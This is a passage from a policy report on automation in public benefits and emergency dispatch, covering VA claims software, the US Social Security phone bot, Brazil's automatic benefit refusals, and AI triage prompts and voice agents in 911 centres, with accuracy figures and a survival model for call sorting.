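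VA's main tool for these claims, Automated Decision Support, uses machine learning to find evidence, and VA does not describe it as generative. The War Horse reported that it searches the veteran's file and federal records and compiles a summary sheet for the employee who sets the rating. For example, it can check whether a Navy veteran served close enough to a certain area for the law to presume that service caused an illness. VA official Margarita Devlin told Congress in April that the tool "will not deny a claim", according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026).

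An employee can still deny a claim because the tool missed something. In 2023 VA's inspector general found that the tool had overlooked relevant information and contributed to inaccurate decisions. VA has since improved it, and the inspector general accepted those changes in December 2025. Jason Anderson, who rated claims until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool sped up the work but that he often had to find what it had missed. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that VA employees were still describing mistakes in November 2026 that could delay or deny benefits.

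VA's accuracy figures don't show whether the tool helps. In April the department put its accuracy at 94 percent for individual medical issues and 83 percent for whole claims. These figures are consistent, since staff who decide each issue correctly 94 percent of the time would get every issue right in about 83 percent of claims with three issues. The whole-claim figure is the better guide to a veteran's chance of a fully correct decision. Accuracy was at a two-year high, which is evidence against the view that automation has made decisions worse. But accuracy on individual issues had been about 97 percent in early 2022, before VA hired thousands of inexperienced staff, so changes in the workforce make the software's effect hard to isolate.

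Trained employees may also make decisions without enough care. In 2024 someone alleged that a manager in Philadelphia was letting a senior employee "blindly" approve hundreds of decisions a day. Even 200 a day would leave less than two and a half minutes for each. The VA's inspector general concluded in *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) that the employee had inaccurately authorised thousands of decisions.

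Staff also make many mistakes when they propose to reduce or end a veteran's compensation. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimates that about 34 percent of such cases closed in 2024 (9,300 of 27,100) contained at least one error. In about 4,000 cases, staff had not given the veteran proper notice, although the law requires a notice and 60 days to send evidence before any cut.

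Denial letters can contain errors that look AI-generated but may not be. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) describes the case of Paul Rushing, an Army veteran who had a stroke at 54. His denial mentioned medical issues unrelated to his case and cited a doctor's finding on a question that, by his account, the doctor had never evaluated. Rushing suspected that someone had copied text from another veteran's letter.

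VA is also considering generative AI. Thomas (2026), chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, told Congress in *VA Disability Benefits* that VA expects the technology to be able to sort documents and make preliminary decisions. Thomas warned that such systems are hard to inspect, which could make errors harder to detect and appeals more complicated. VA has indefinitely paused a separate plan for a tool that would propose a disability rating for staff to approve.

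### Survivors' benefits granted without a person

Orifici's assurance covered disability claims. For some survivors of veterans who died from service-related conditions, VA's software grants a monthly benefit with no human involvement. This rule-based system extracts data from documents such as the death certificate, applies fixed rules, and writes the decision and the letter. It never denies a claim by itself and sends any it cannot grant to staff.

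VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a sample from about 8,100 automated grants in the year to August 2024 and found that the evidence supported most of them. At least 2 percent led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. Some of these grants lacked medical evidence linking the death to military service. Others had the wrong start date or left out extra money for a caregiver, so errors can also lead to underpayment.

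The explanations were much worse than the decisions. At least 8,000 of the grants had a legal or procedural flaw in the decision or the letter. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, even when the system had probably used other documents. At least 7,000 notices left out findings in the survivor's favour, which normally bind officials who later review the claim. An analyst had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, but VA closed the report the same month without fixing them. In its quality checks on automated claims, VA mostly tested whether the software had worked as designed and gave little attention to the letters.

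Fixed rules also go out of date. MeriTalk reported that an estimated 83 percent of 12,500 automated claims in a related system for burial benefits contained an error. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) traces some of the wrong payments to VA's delays in updating the rules.

A 2022 law required VA to explain how it would follow certain automation principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA did not tell Congress in its plan that the software was already granting survivors' claims from start to finish.

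### The Social Security phone bot

Since April 2025, callers to the US Social Security Administration (SSA) have first reached an automated assistant that answers questions but does not decide claims. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes it as generative. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, describes a conversational chatbot that answers 74 common questions. That sounds closer to software that recognises a question and plays a prepared answer, so the assistant may be only partly generative.

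An employee joins a call only if the caller says "agent". Staff answer on weekdays from 8 am to 7 pm. If the expected wait is more than five minutes, the system offers a callback. It tries to reach the caller three times, and the agency cancels any callbacks it has not made by the end of the day.

In *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), SSA reports that its average speed of answer fell from 28 minutes in fiscal year 2024 to 5.6 minutes in fiscal year 2026, and that automation now handles 40 percent of calls. The first figure is easy to misread because SSA counts callers who accept the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. If 75 of 100 callers accept a callback and the other 25 hold for 20 minutes, the average speed of answer is five minutes, although nobody spoke to a person that quickly.

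According to the inspector general, the official average wait in September 2025 was seven minutes, but callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about an hour. Over the fiscal year, about 25 million calls ended without service. Frank Bisignano, who heads SSA, has said that the agency measures waiting times as every industry does, according to Rep. Larson's office.

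The bot was only part of the reason phone service improved during 2025. The official average wait fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, when SSA began moving about 1,000 local office employees onto the phone line each day. Those employees could not serve visitors on the same days.

None of these figures measures whether the bot's answers are correct. In the agency's survey, 87 percent of callers said SSA had resolved their problem on first contact, but people who spoke only to the bot could not take the survey. AARP made about 25 test calls, too few to estimate an error rate, and found that the bot sometimes confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme for people with little money. A lawyer in Philadelphia told AARP that when a client asked about a disability overpayment, the bot talked about railway pensions. The lawyer said the bot had improved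 a lot since its launch, but that clients with cognitive problems often need a trained person to help them work out what to ask.

### Automatic refusals in Brazil

Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS) goes further than VA by letting software refuse claims. One component of its non-generative system uses machine learning to group similar claims and find those suitable for an automatic decision, and another carries out preset actions when a new claim matches a known pattern. Staff handle the claims the system does not decide. INSS aimed to complete 55 percent of claims automatically by the end of 2025.

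The federal audit court estimated that 10.94 percent of automatic refusals were wrong, compared with 13.20 percent of refusals by staff (Imenes, 2025). The two rates are not directly comparable. The refusals by staff came from 2023 and the automatic ones from the first five months of 2024, according to Anota Manaus. Staff also probably received the harder claims. In another 28.64 percent of the automatic refusals, the court found inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong decision. If all of those refusals were wrong too, the software's error rate would be nearly 40 percent.

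Software refused 280,231 claims for six types of benefit in the first half of 2025, according to INSS's *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026), an internal audit. Even at the lower rate, with 10.94 percent of those refusals wrong, about 30,700 people would have lost a benefit they were owed, at least until they challenged the decision.

The auditors examined 261 automatic refusals and found that 110, or 42 percent, relied on answers that conflicted with the claimant's own documents or contribution record. These claimants may not all have qualified. But the software used the answer on the form, when a caseworker who opened the file could have seen the conflict and asked which version was right.

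Rural workers such as small farmers and fishers often have no payroll records, so they can declare their own periods of work. When government databases could not confirm a period, the system sometimes refused the claim, even though INSS's rules required a person to review it. In these cases, a missing record may only mean that the person never worked for an employer who kept one.

Automatic approvals also caused problems. Auditors checked 60 approved claims and found that in 50 of them, the monthly pension differed from the amount the claimant had seen when applying. The system did not guarantee claimants a chance to add documents before it set the amount. A further review by the audit court found that automation had only partly achieved aims such as shorter queues, according to JML Grupo's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026).

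### Dividing the work between software and staff

These cases support automating some steps, provided the agency has the facts it needs.

| Step | What software can do | When a person should take over |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a pension | Apply the formula to a complete record | The record has a gap or the claimant disputes it |
| Increasing a pension on a known date | Make the change and notify the claimant | The increase depends on a fact the agency does not hold |
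| Approving a claim | Grant it when the evidence meets every condition | Any condition is unmet or unclear |
| Assessing a disability | Find and organise the medical evidence | Doctors disagree, or the rating depends on judgement |
| Following up when a claimant does not reply | Send reminders | The claimant may be too ill or confused to respond |

Calculating payments from complete records is the safest step to automate, and Britain's experience suggests that leaving it to people can be expensive. It is harder to know whether a record is complete. Software can flag an unexplained six-year gap, but somebody may have to ask whether the claimant was raising children, working abroad or employed by a firm that never sent in its contributions. A language model could help by searching old letters for clues, as long as a person checks what it finds.

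Clear approvals are also good candidates for automation. The Social Security Administration (2026) has used software to process more than 340,000 claims for Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older people, from application to decision, and is now extending the method to some retirement claims. Setting a pension is more complicated than enrolling someone in Medicare, because the agency can approve a pension but set it too low for the rest of the person's life. The agency should therefore show new pensioners the earnings and years it counted, and have staff check a sample of approvals for underpayments.

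Officials need to weigh disputed medical evidence themselves. A disability file can run to more than 1,000 pages, and software that finds the relevant ones saves time. But two competent doctors may disagree about how far someone can walk or whether military service caused an illness. A model could summarise both opinions accurately without settling which deserves more weight. The official has to read the reports, and may need to question the claimant or order another examination.

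Incapacity is the hardest problem to handle automatically, because it can stop claimants from using the safeguards meant for them. VA can reduce a veteran's compensation for missing a medical re-examination. Software can log the absence, but it may have no record that the veteran was in hospital or has dementia. A confused claimant who rings the agency may also not know to say "agent" to reach a person. An employee should therefore contact the claimant, or whoever looks after them, before the agency cuts a payment.

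## Emergency calls and dispatch

A late ambulance can't be put right afterwards in the way that a pension agency can correct an old mistake by paying arrears. The caller gets no decision letter and has no right of appeal, so a lawsuit is often the only remedy. In 2022 a Seattle woman waited ten hours for an ambulance, and her estate sued after she died. The city's ambulance contractor settled the case on confidential terms, according to EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026), and this limits what the public can learn from it. As EMS1 notes, it isn't clear that the wait caused her death. The fire department had not yet started using AI prompts at the time.

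A second opinion also takes time. In a Copenhagen trial, medical dispatchers took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise a cardiac arrest. Waiting 30 seconds for a colleague's approval would have made that delay almost 30 percent longer. It is usually better to send the crew first and check while it is on the way. A dispatcher can recall an ambulance if the problem turns out to be minor, but a caller who has been told not to expect one may not ring back. Human attention therefore matters most when someone is about to lower a call's priority or send the caller elsewhere.

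### The stages of a call

In Seattle, call-takers answer 911 calls in under 15 seconds on average and pass medical calls to the fire department's dispatchers, according to the City of Seattle's *911 Communications Center*. The dispatchers must then find out what is wrong from someone who may be frightened or speak little English. *DispatchMAS* (2025) cites language models that classify a call's urgency, help with triage (sorting patients by urgency) and summarise the conversation. The table shows where these and other uses fit, with a check for each that takes only seconds.

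| Stage | What staff do | What AI can do | A quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Pick up and find out which service the caller needs | Take the call as a voice agent | Let the caller ask for a person at any point |
| Locate | Confirm the address | Transcribe or translate it | Read the address back to the caller |
| Classify | Ask scripted questions about the problem | Translate answers, or prompt the call-taker to consider a condition | Repeat the question that would change the category |
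| Prioritise | Decide how quickly help must arrive | Suggest a priority | Have a person confirm any lower priority |
| Dispatch | Choose and brief a crew | Summarise the call, or match it with others about the same event | Give the crew the transcript as well |
| Advise | Tell the caller what to do until help arrives | Translate the instructions | Ask the caller to describe what they are doing |

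A mistranslated word can affect the advice given to the caller as well as the call's category and priority. The call-taker can't hear the mistake, so asking a question with a simple answer ("Is she awake now?") is a better check than rereading the transcript. Call-takers can miss the same kind of error in transcription if they read instead of listening, though transcription seems safer and the EU AI Act's high-risk category for emergency calls doesn't include it.

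A summary for the crew can leave something out, just as a summary of a benefits file can. "Fall, conscious, head injury" is accurate but much less useful if the caller also said that the patient takes blood thinners. Paramedics have a chance to catch the omission when they examine the patient, which a benefits caseworker doesn't have. But by then they may have driven too slowly or left without the right equipment.

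In a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, respondents favoured starting with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, which are less dangerous uses of AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). The survey also found that 42 percent of centres are "using, piloting or evaluating" AI, but this figure includes centres that are only considering a product, so it gives little indication of how many rely on it.

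### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The best evidence on AI prompts during real emergency calls comes from a randomised trial of a predictive model. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether the model could help dispatchers in Copenhagen, most of them nurses, recognise cardiac arrests. The software turned speech into text and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen.

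From September 2018 to December 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 5,242 suspected cardiac arrests to two groups. Dispatchers saw the system's alerts for only one group. A dispatcher who accepted an alert was supposed to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately. The researchers then used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to check which patients had had a cardiac arrest. After they excluded false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation, 654 calls remained.

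| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But the model alone would have done better than the dispatchers. It flagged all 654 of these arrests, including the 54 that dispatchers missed, and in the group that saw alerts it was about 20 seconds faster on average. Like the caseworkers in Los Angeles who rejected correct suggestions, the dispatchers did not make full use of the model's correct alerts.

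Dispatchers had reason to be wary, because 82 percent of the alerts shown to them were false. The software also did not explain its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could not tell whether an alert came from a description of strange breathing or from a misheard word. Following every alert in both groups would have caught the 54 missed arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 percent, or about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. A city with spare crews might accept this, but when every ambulance is in use, a false alert could divert one from another patient.

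The trial leaves open whether the alerts help. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 percent of cardiac arrests, so perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

The trial also left out arrests that the model missed. Across all the calls it processed, the model recognised 85.0 percent of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 percent for dispatchers. A dispatcher who trusts the software may feel reassured when no alert appears for one of the other 15 percent. That would be a form of automation bias, which a study limited to calls with alerts cannot detect.

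### Prompts in Seattle

Since December 2023, AI from the Danish company Corti has listened to every medical 911 call in Seattle and prompted dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line in Texas. These prompts can encourage dispatchers to send less help, whereas Copenhagen's software urged them to send more. *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fire department did not tell the public or put the system through the review required for surveillance technology. It is unclear whether the prompts come from a generative or a predictive model.

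The city has good reason to want a nurse line, because a caller who needs only a clinic appointment can tie up an ambulance that someone else needs urgently. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins says calls are rising rapidly while the number of crews is limited. When the nurse line began, before the AI prompts, the Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year.

Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, told The Seattle Times that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority" (*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, 2026). But GeekWire reported that the department's medical director credited the software's prompts with increasing the number of calls sent to the nurse line. If the director is right, the software changes what happens to callers even though a dispatcher makes every decision.

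Nobody can judge whether the change is an improvement without knowing what happened to those callers. Scoggins acknowledged at a council hearing in September 2026 that the department was not tracking calls after diverting them, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that city officials were considering tracking ambulance wait times. Wait times would not cover callers who never got an ambulance, however. If 1 percent of 9,000 diverted callers needed one, that would be 90 people a year. The department could look for them by comparing diverted calls with later 911 calls and hospital admissions, much as the Copenhagen researchers used the cardiac arrest registry.

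A city technology officer recommended safeguards in 2019, including a plan to share details with the public, but the recommendations apparently led to almost no action, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The officer's memo warned of bias linked to accents, disabilities and race. Experts have since urged the city to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). In Tech Policy Lab's *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle’s AI use in 911 calls* (2026), Ryan Calo, the law professor who wrote with Citron about automated agencies, objects that callers may not know the company is involved. A caller who doesn't know that software suggested the nurse line has less reason to insist on an ambulance.

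### Emergencies that language models miss

Triage can fail by treating an emergency as less urgent than it is (under-triage) or by treating a minor problem as an emergency (over-triage). Under-triage harms the caller, while over-triage takes crews away from other people. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* measured both kinds of error in models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 150 answers, 50 of them about high-risk cases.

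| Model | Under-triage, all cases | Over-triage, all cases | Under-triage, high-risk cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% | 22% |

The last column matters most for emergency calls, and for each model it is higher than the overall rate. These figures are imprecise because there were only 50 high-risk cases. The best model under-triaged four of them, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 19 percent. Newer models may well do better, but these were questions from patients, and a model on an emergency line has to handle background noise and callers who leave out the most important fact.

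*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* used conversations from a Korean emergency department, which brought it closer to real conditions. Words such as "bleeding" and "pain" often led the models to treat minor problems as urgent. Under-triage was common when important context was missing, such as why a patient had come from another hospital. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, were slower and did worse than simpler models. Later reasoning models may be more accurate, but callers still have to wait for them to finish reasoning.

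*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89 percent overall accuracy for six models tested on urological cases. The models generally recognised cases that needed immediate hospital care, but more often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with those that could be monitored at home. However, half of the test cases needed immediate care, a far higher share than among actual callers, so a program that always recommended it would have scored 50 percent. Only 0.7 percent of the calls analysed in Copenhagen concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest, and when a condition is that rare, even a small rate of false alarms produces more false alerts than true ones.

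The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates from 2 to 17 percent and over-triage rates from 8 to 29 percent. None of the studies it covered reported a serious injury or death caused by the software. This is somewhat reassuring, but people in immediate danger are more likely to call an ambulance than to use a general practice's triage tool.

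Human triage is also uneven. In England, *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone* found that the odds of a potential under-triage were 7.8 times higher for clinicians near the top of the range than for those near the bottom, or 16 times higher when the researchers judged under-triage by hospital admissions within a day. The odds were also 66 percent higher in calls under five minutes than in calls of 10 to 15 minutes. Haste may be the cause, but clinicians may also spend less time on patients who sound well. Still, a centre should compare a model's triage with that of its own staff on a busy night.

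Police calls raise a further problem because callers often describe other people. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models written 911 calls and asked them to choose one of five priorities for each, from "omega" (no officer needed) to "echo" (an immediate danger requiring specialists). Each call had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man. The researchers collected 19,800 answers in English and Mandarin.

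These details made little difference when the danger was clear, as in a hostage-taking, but they shifted the priority in ambiguous situations, such as a man with a backpack standing near a monument. Religious appearance had the largest effect. Gender mattered more in Mandarin and race more in English, and in some scenarios the effect contradicted the usual stereotype. A dispatcher therefore can't correct for the bias by always raising or always lowering the model's priority. But Guey and colleagues have published their method and calls, so an agency can run the same test on its own scenarios before buying a model.

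### Voice agents on non-emergency lines

By late 2026 several American agencies had put AI voice agents on their non-emergency lines. A survey that Guey and colleagues cite found that one in four dispatch jobs was vacant between 2019 and 2022, and the same staff often answer both emergency and non-emergency calls. A call about a noisy party can therefore delay the answer to a call about a fire.

In Lake County, Indiana, an AI agent called AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Police in La Mesa, California, had started using an AI assistant by July to cut waiting times, according to KGTV's *La Mesa Police launch AI assistant for non-emergency calls* (2026). In Boulder, Colorado, an agent called Ashley is to answer the police non-emergency line, according to *Colo. Police Department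 to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that a regional dispatch centre planned to introduce its multilingual agent in phases.

The agents are cheap compared with staff. According to *AI to assist Santa Maria Police with nonemergency calls* (White, 2026), Santa Maria, California, will pay about $305,000 for three years, or roughly $102,000 a year. Staffing one desk around the clock at $40 an hour would cost about $350,000 a year.

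Salt Lake County plans to start using an AI agent on its non-emergency line on 4 December. Its centre receives about 850,000 calls a year, of which 600,000 are non-emergency, and about 70 percent of those are routine questions such as how to file a police report. The agent can answer such questions in 30 languages and send information by text or email. It is supposed to connect the caller to a dispatcher at any sign of an emergency, and people will still answer every 911 call, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

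The risk lies in emergency calls that do not sound like emergencies. If one in 100 of Salt Lake County's non-emergency calls were really an emergency, and the agent failed to transfer 5 percent of those, 300 people a year would be talking to software when they needed a dispatcher. Some callers also have to hide why they are calling. After news of AI on New Orleans' emergency line, one online commenter asked what would happen to someone who pretends to order a pizza. An experienced call-taker may recognise that as a request for help, so agencies should include such calls when they test an agent.

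Agencies have said much more about how transfers should work than about how often they fail. The most serious allegation concerns a crisis line, not a dispatch centre. Nicol (2026), in *Allegheny County, PA, Firefighter Found Dead after AI Chatbot Answered National Suicide Hotline*, reports that a Pennsylvania firefighter's family has filed a lawsuit alleging that an AI chatbot answered when he contacted the national suicide hotline. The family says that after he described his plan to kill himself, the chatbot asked about his pain level and a survey. No court has ruled on the claim. If it is true, the handover failed, because he should have been transferred to a person as soon as he described his plan.

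### A surge in calls

The case for letting software answer first is strongest when there are too few call-takers. Suppose a storm has pushed the wait for a call-taker to ten minutes, and five of the next 100 callers have life-threatening emergencies. Each of those five would have an 80 percent chance of surviving if a person answered immediately, and that chance falls by five percentage points for every minute of delay. Suppose also, for simplicity, that call-takers recognise every emergency.

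If everyone queues, the five callers each have a 30 percent chance, so on average 1.5 of them survive.

Now suppose a voice agent answers at once, questions each caller for a minute, and moves those it flags as urgent to the front of the queue, where they wait another half-minute for a person. Flagged callers with real emergencies have a 72.5 percent chance of survival. The agent misses some emergencies and wrongly flags ten of the other 95 callers, which adds about a minute and a half to the wait of everyone it doesn't flag.

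| What happens to the five callers | Survivors if the agent misses 10% | Survivors if the agent misses 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone waits for a person | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The agent sorts callers, and those it misses keep their place in the queue | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| The agent sorts callers, and those it misses get no help in time | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Sorting saves more lives in each of these cases because a ten-minute wait is so dangerous. The result changes as the queue gets shorter. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance of survival when a person answers after *t* minutes, *W* the wait if everyone queues, *a* the time it takes to reach a person through the agent, and *m* the share of emergencies that the agent misses. If missed callers get no help, sorting saves more lives only when:

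*m* < 1 − *S*(*W*)/*S*(*a*)

| Wait for a person | Chance of survival if everyone queues | Sorting saves more lives if the agent misses fewer than |
|---|---:|---:|
| 15 seconds | 79% | Never, because the agent's questions take longer than the wait |
| 2 minutes | 70% | 3% of emergencies |
| 5 minutes | 55% | 24% of emergencies |
| 10 minutes | 30% | 59% of emergencies |

If the three models in the study of breathing problems performed the same way on calls, all of them would miss too many emergencies when the wait was two minutes. With a five-minute wait, all three would pass, though the weakest would barely do so. At Seattle's average answering time of under 15 seconds, even a perfect agent would increase deaths.

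In this example, if callers keep their place in the queue when the agent misses their emergency, and the wait is two minutes or more, the agent could miss over half of the emergencies and still save lives. An agent that can move people up the queue but can't end their calls is therefore much less risky than one that sends people to a website.

Over-triage weakens the case for sorting, because an agent that flagged every caller would recreate the original queue and add a minute to it. Software can also fail when it is most needed, since a storm that fills the phone lines may also cut power or internet connections. During the Copenhagen trial, the model processed only 75 percent of calls because of downtime. The centre needs a system that sends calls straight to staff when the agent stops working.

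### Who should answer first

On emergency lines where people answer within seconds, a person should answer first, with AI giving advice. The centre can reduce the risk of bad advice by treating prompts to send more help differently from prompts to send less. A prompt to send more help can appear immediately, since a mistake usually means an unnecessary ambulance. Before accepting a prompt to send less help, the dispatcher could ask a fixed set of questions about danger signs and record the answers. The centre should also check what happened to a random sample of the callers it diverted.

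Having an AI agent answer first suits non-emergency lines, where most callers want information, provided it transfers emergencies immediately. Transferred calls have to go to the front of the emergency queue, because a caller who lands at the back has lost time by talking to the agent. Staff can test this by making calls in which the emergency emerges slowly, including some in other languages, and timing how long it takes to reach a person. They should also listen to a sample of calls that the agent did not transfer, to find emergencies it missed.

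New Orleans has an AI tool on its emergency line, made by the company Carbyne, that can answer only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. The tool asks whether the call is about that crash. If so, it can give the caller an update, and otherwise it sends the call to a person, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). The city had used the tool for about two years before a newspaper headline in 2026 suggested that AI would replace its call-takers.

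This is a sensible use because one crash can produce dozens of calls, most of which add no new information. The tool could still do harm if it misses something new, such as a caller's report that a passenger has stopped breathing, so it needs to ask whether anything has changed before it ends the call. A centre that wants to extend the approach to storms could use its own miss rate to set the waiting time after which the agent takes over, and hand calls back to staff as soon as the queue shortens. A system that runs only during a crisis gets little routine testing, so staff would have to rehearse with it on quiet days.
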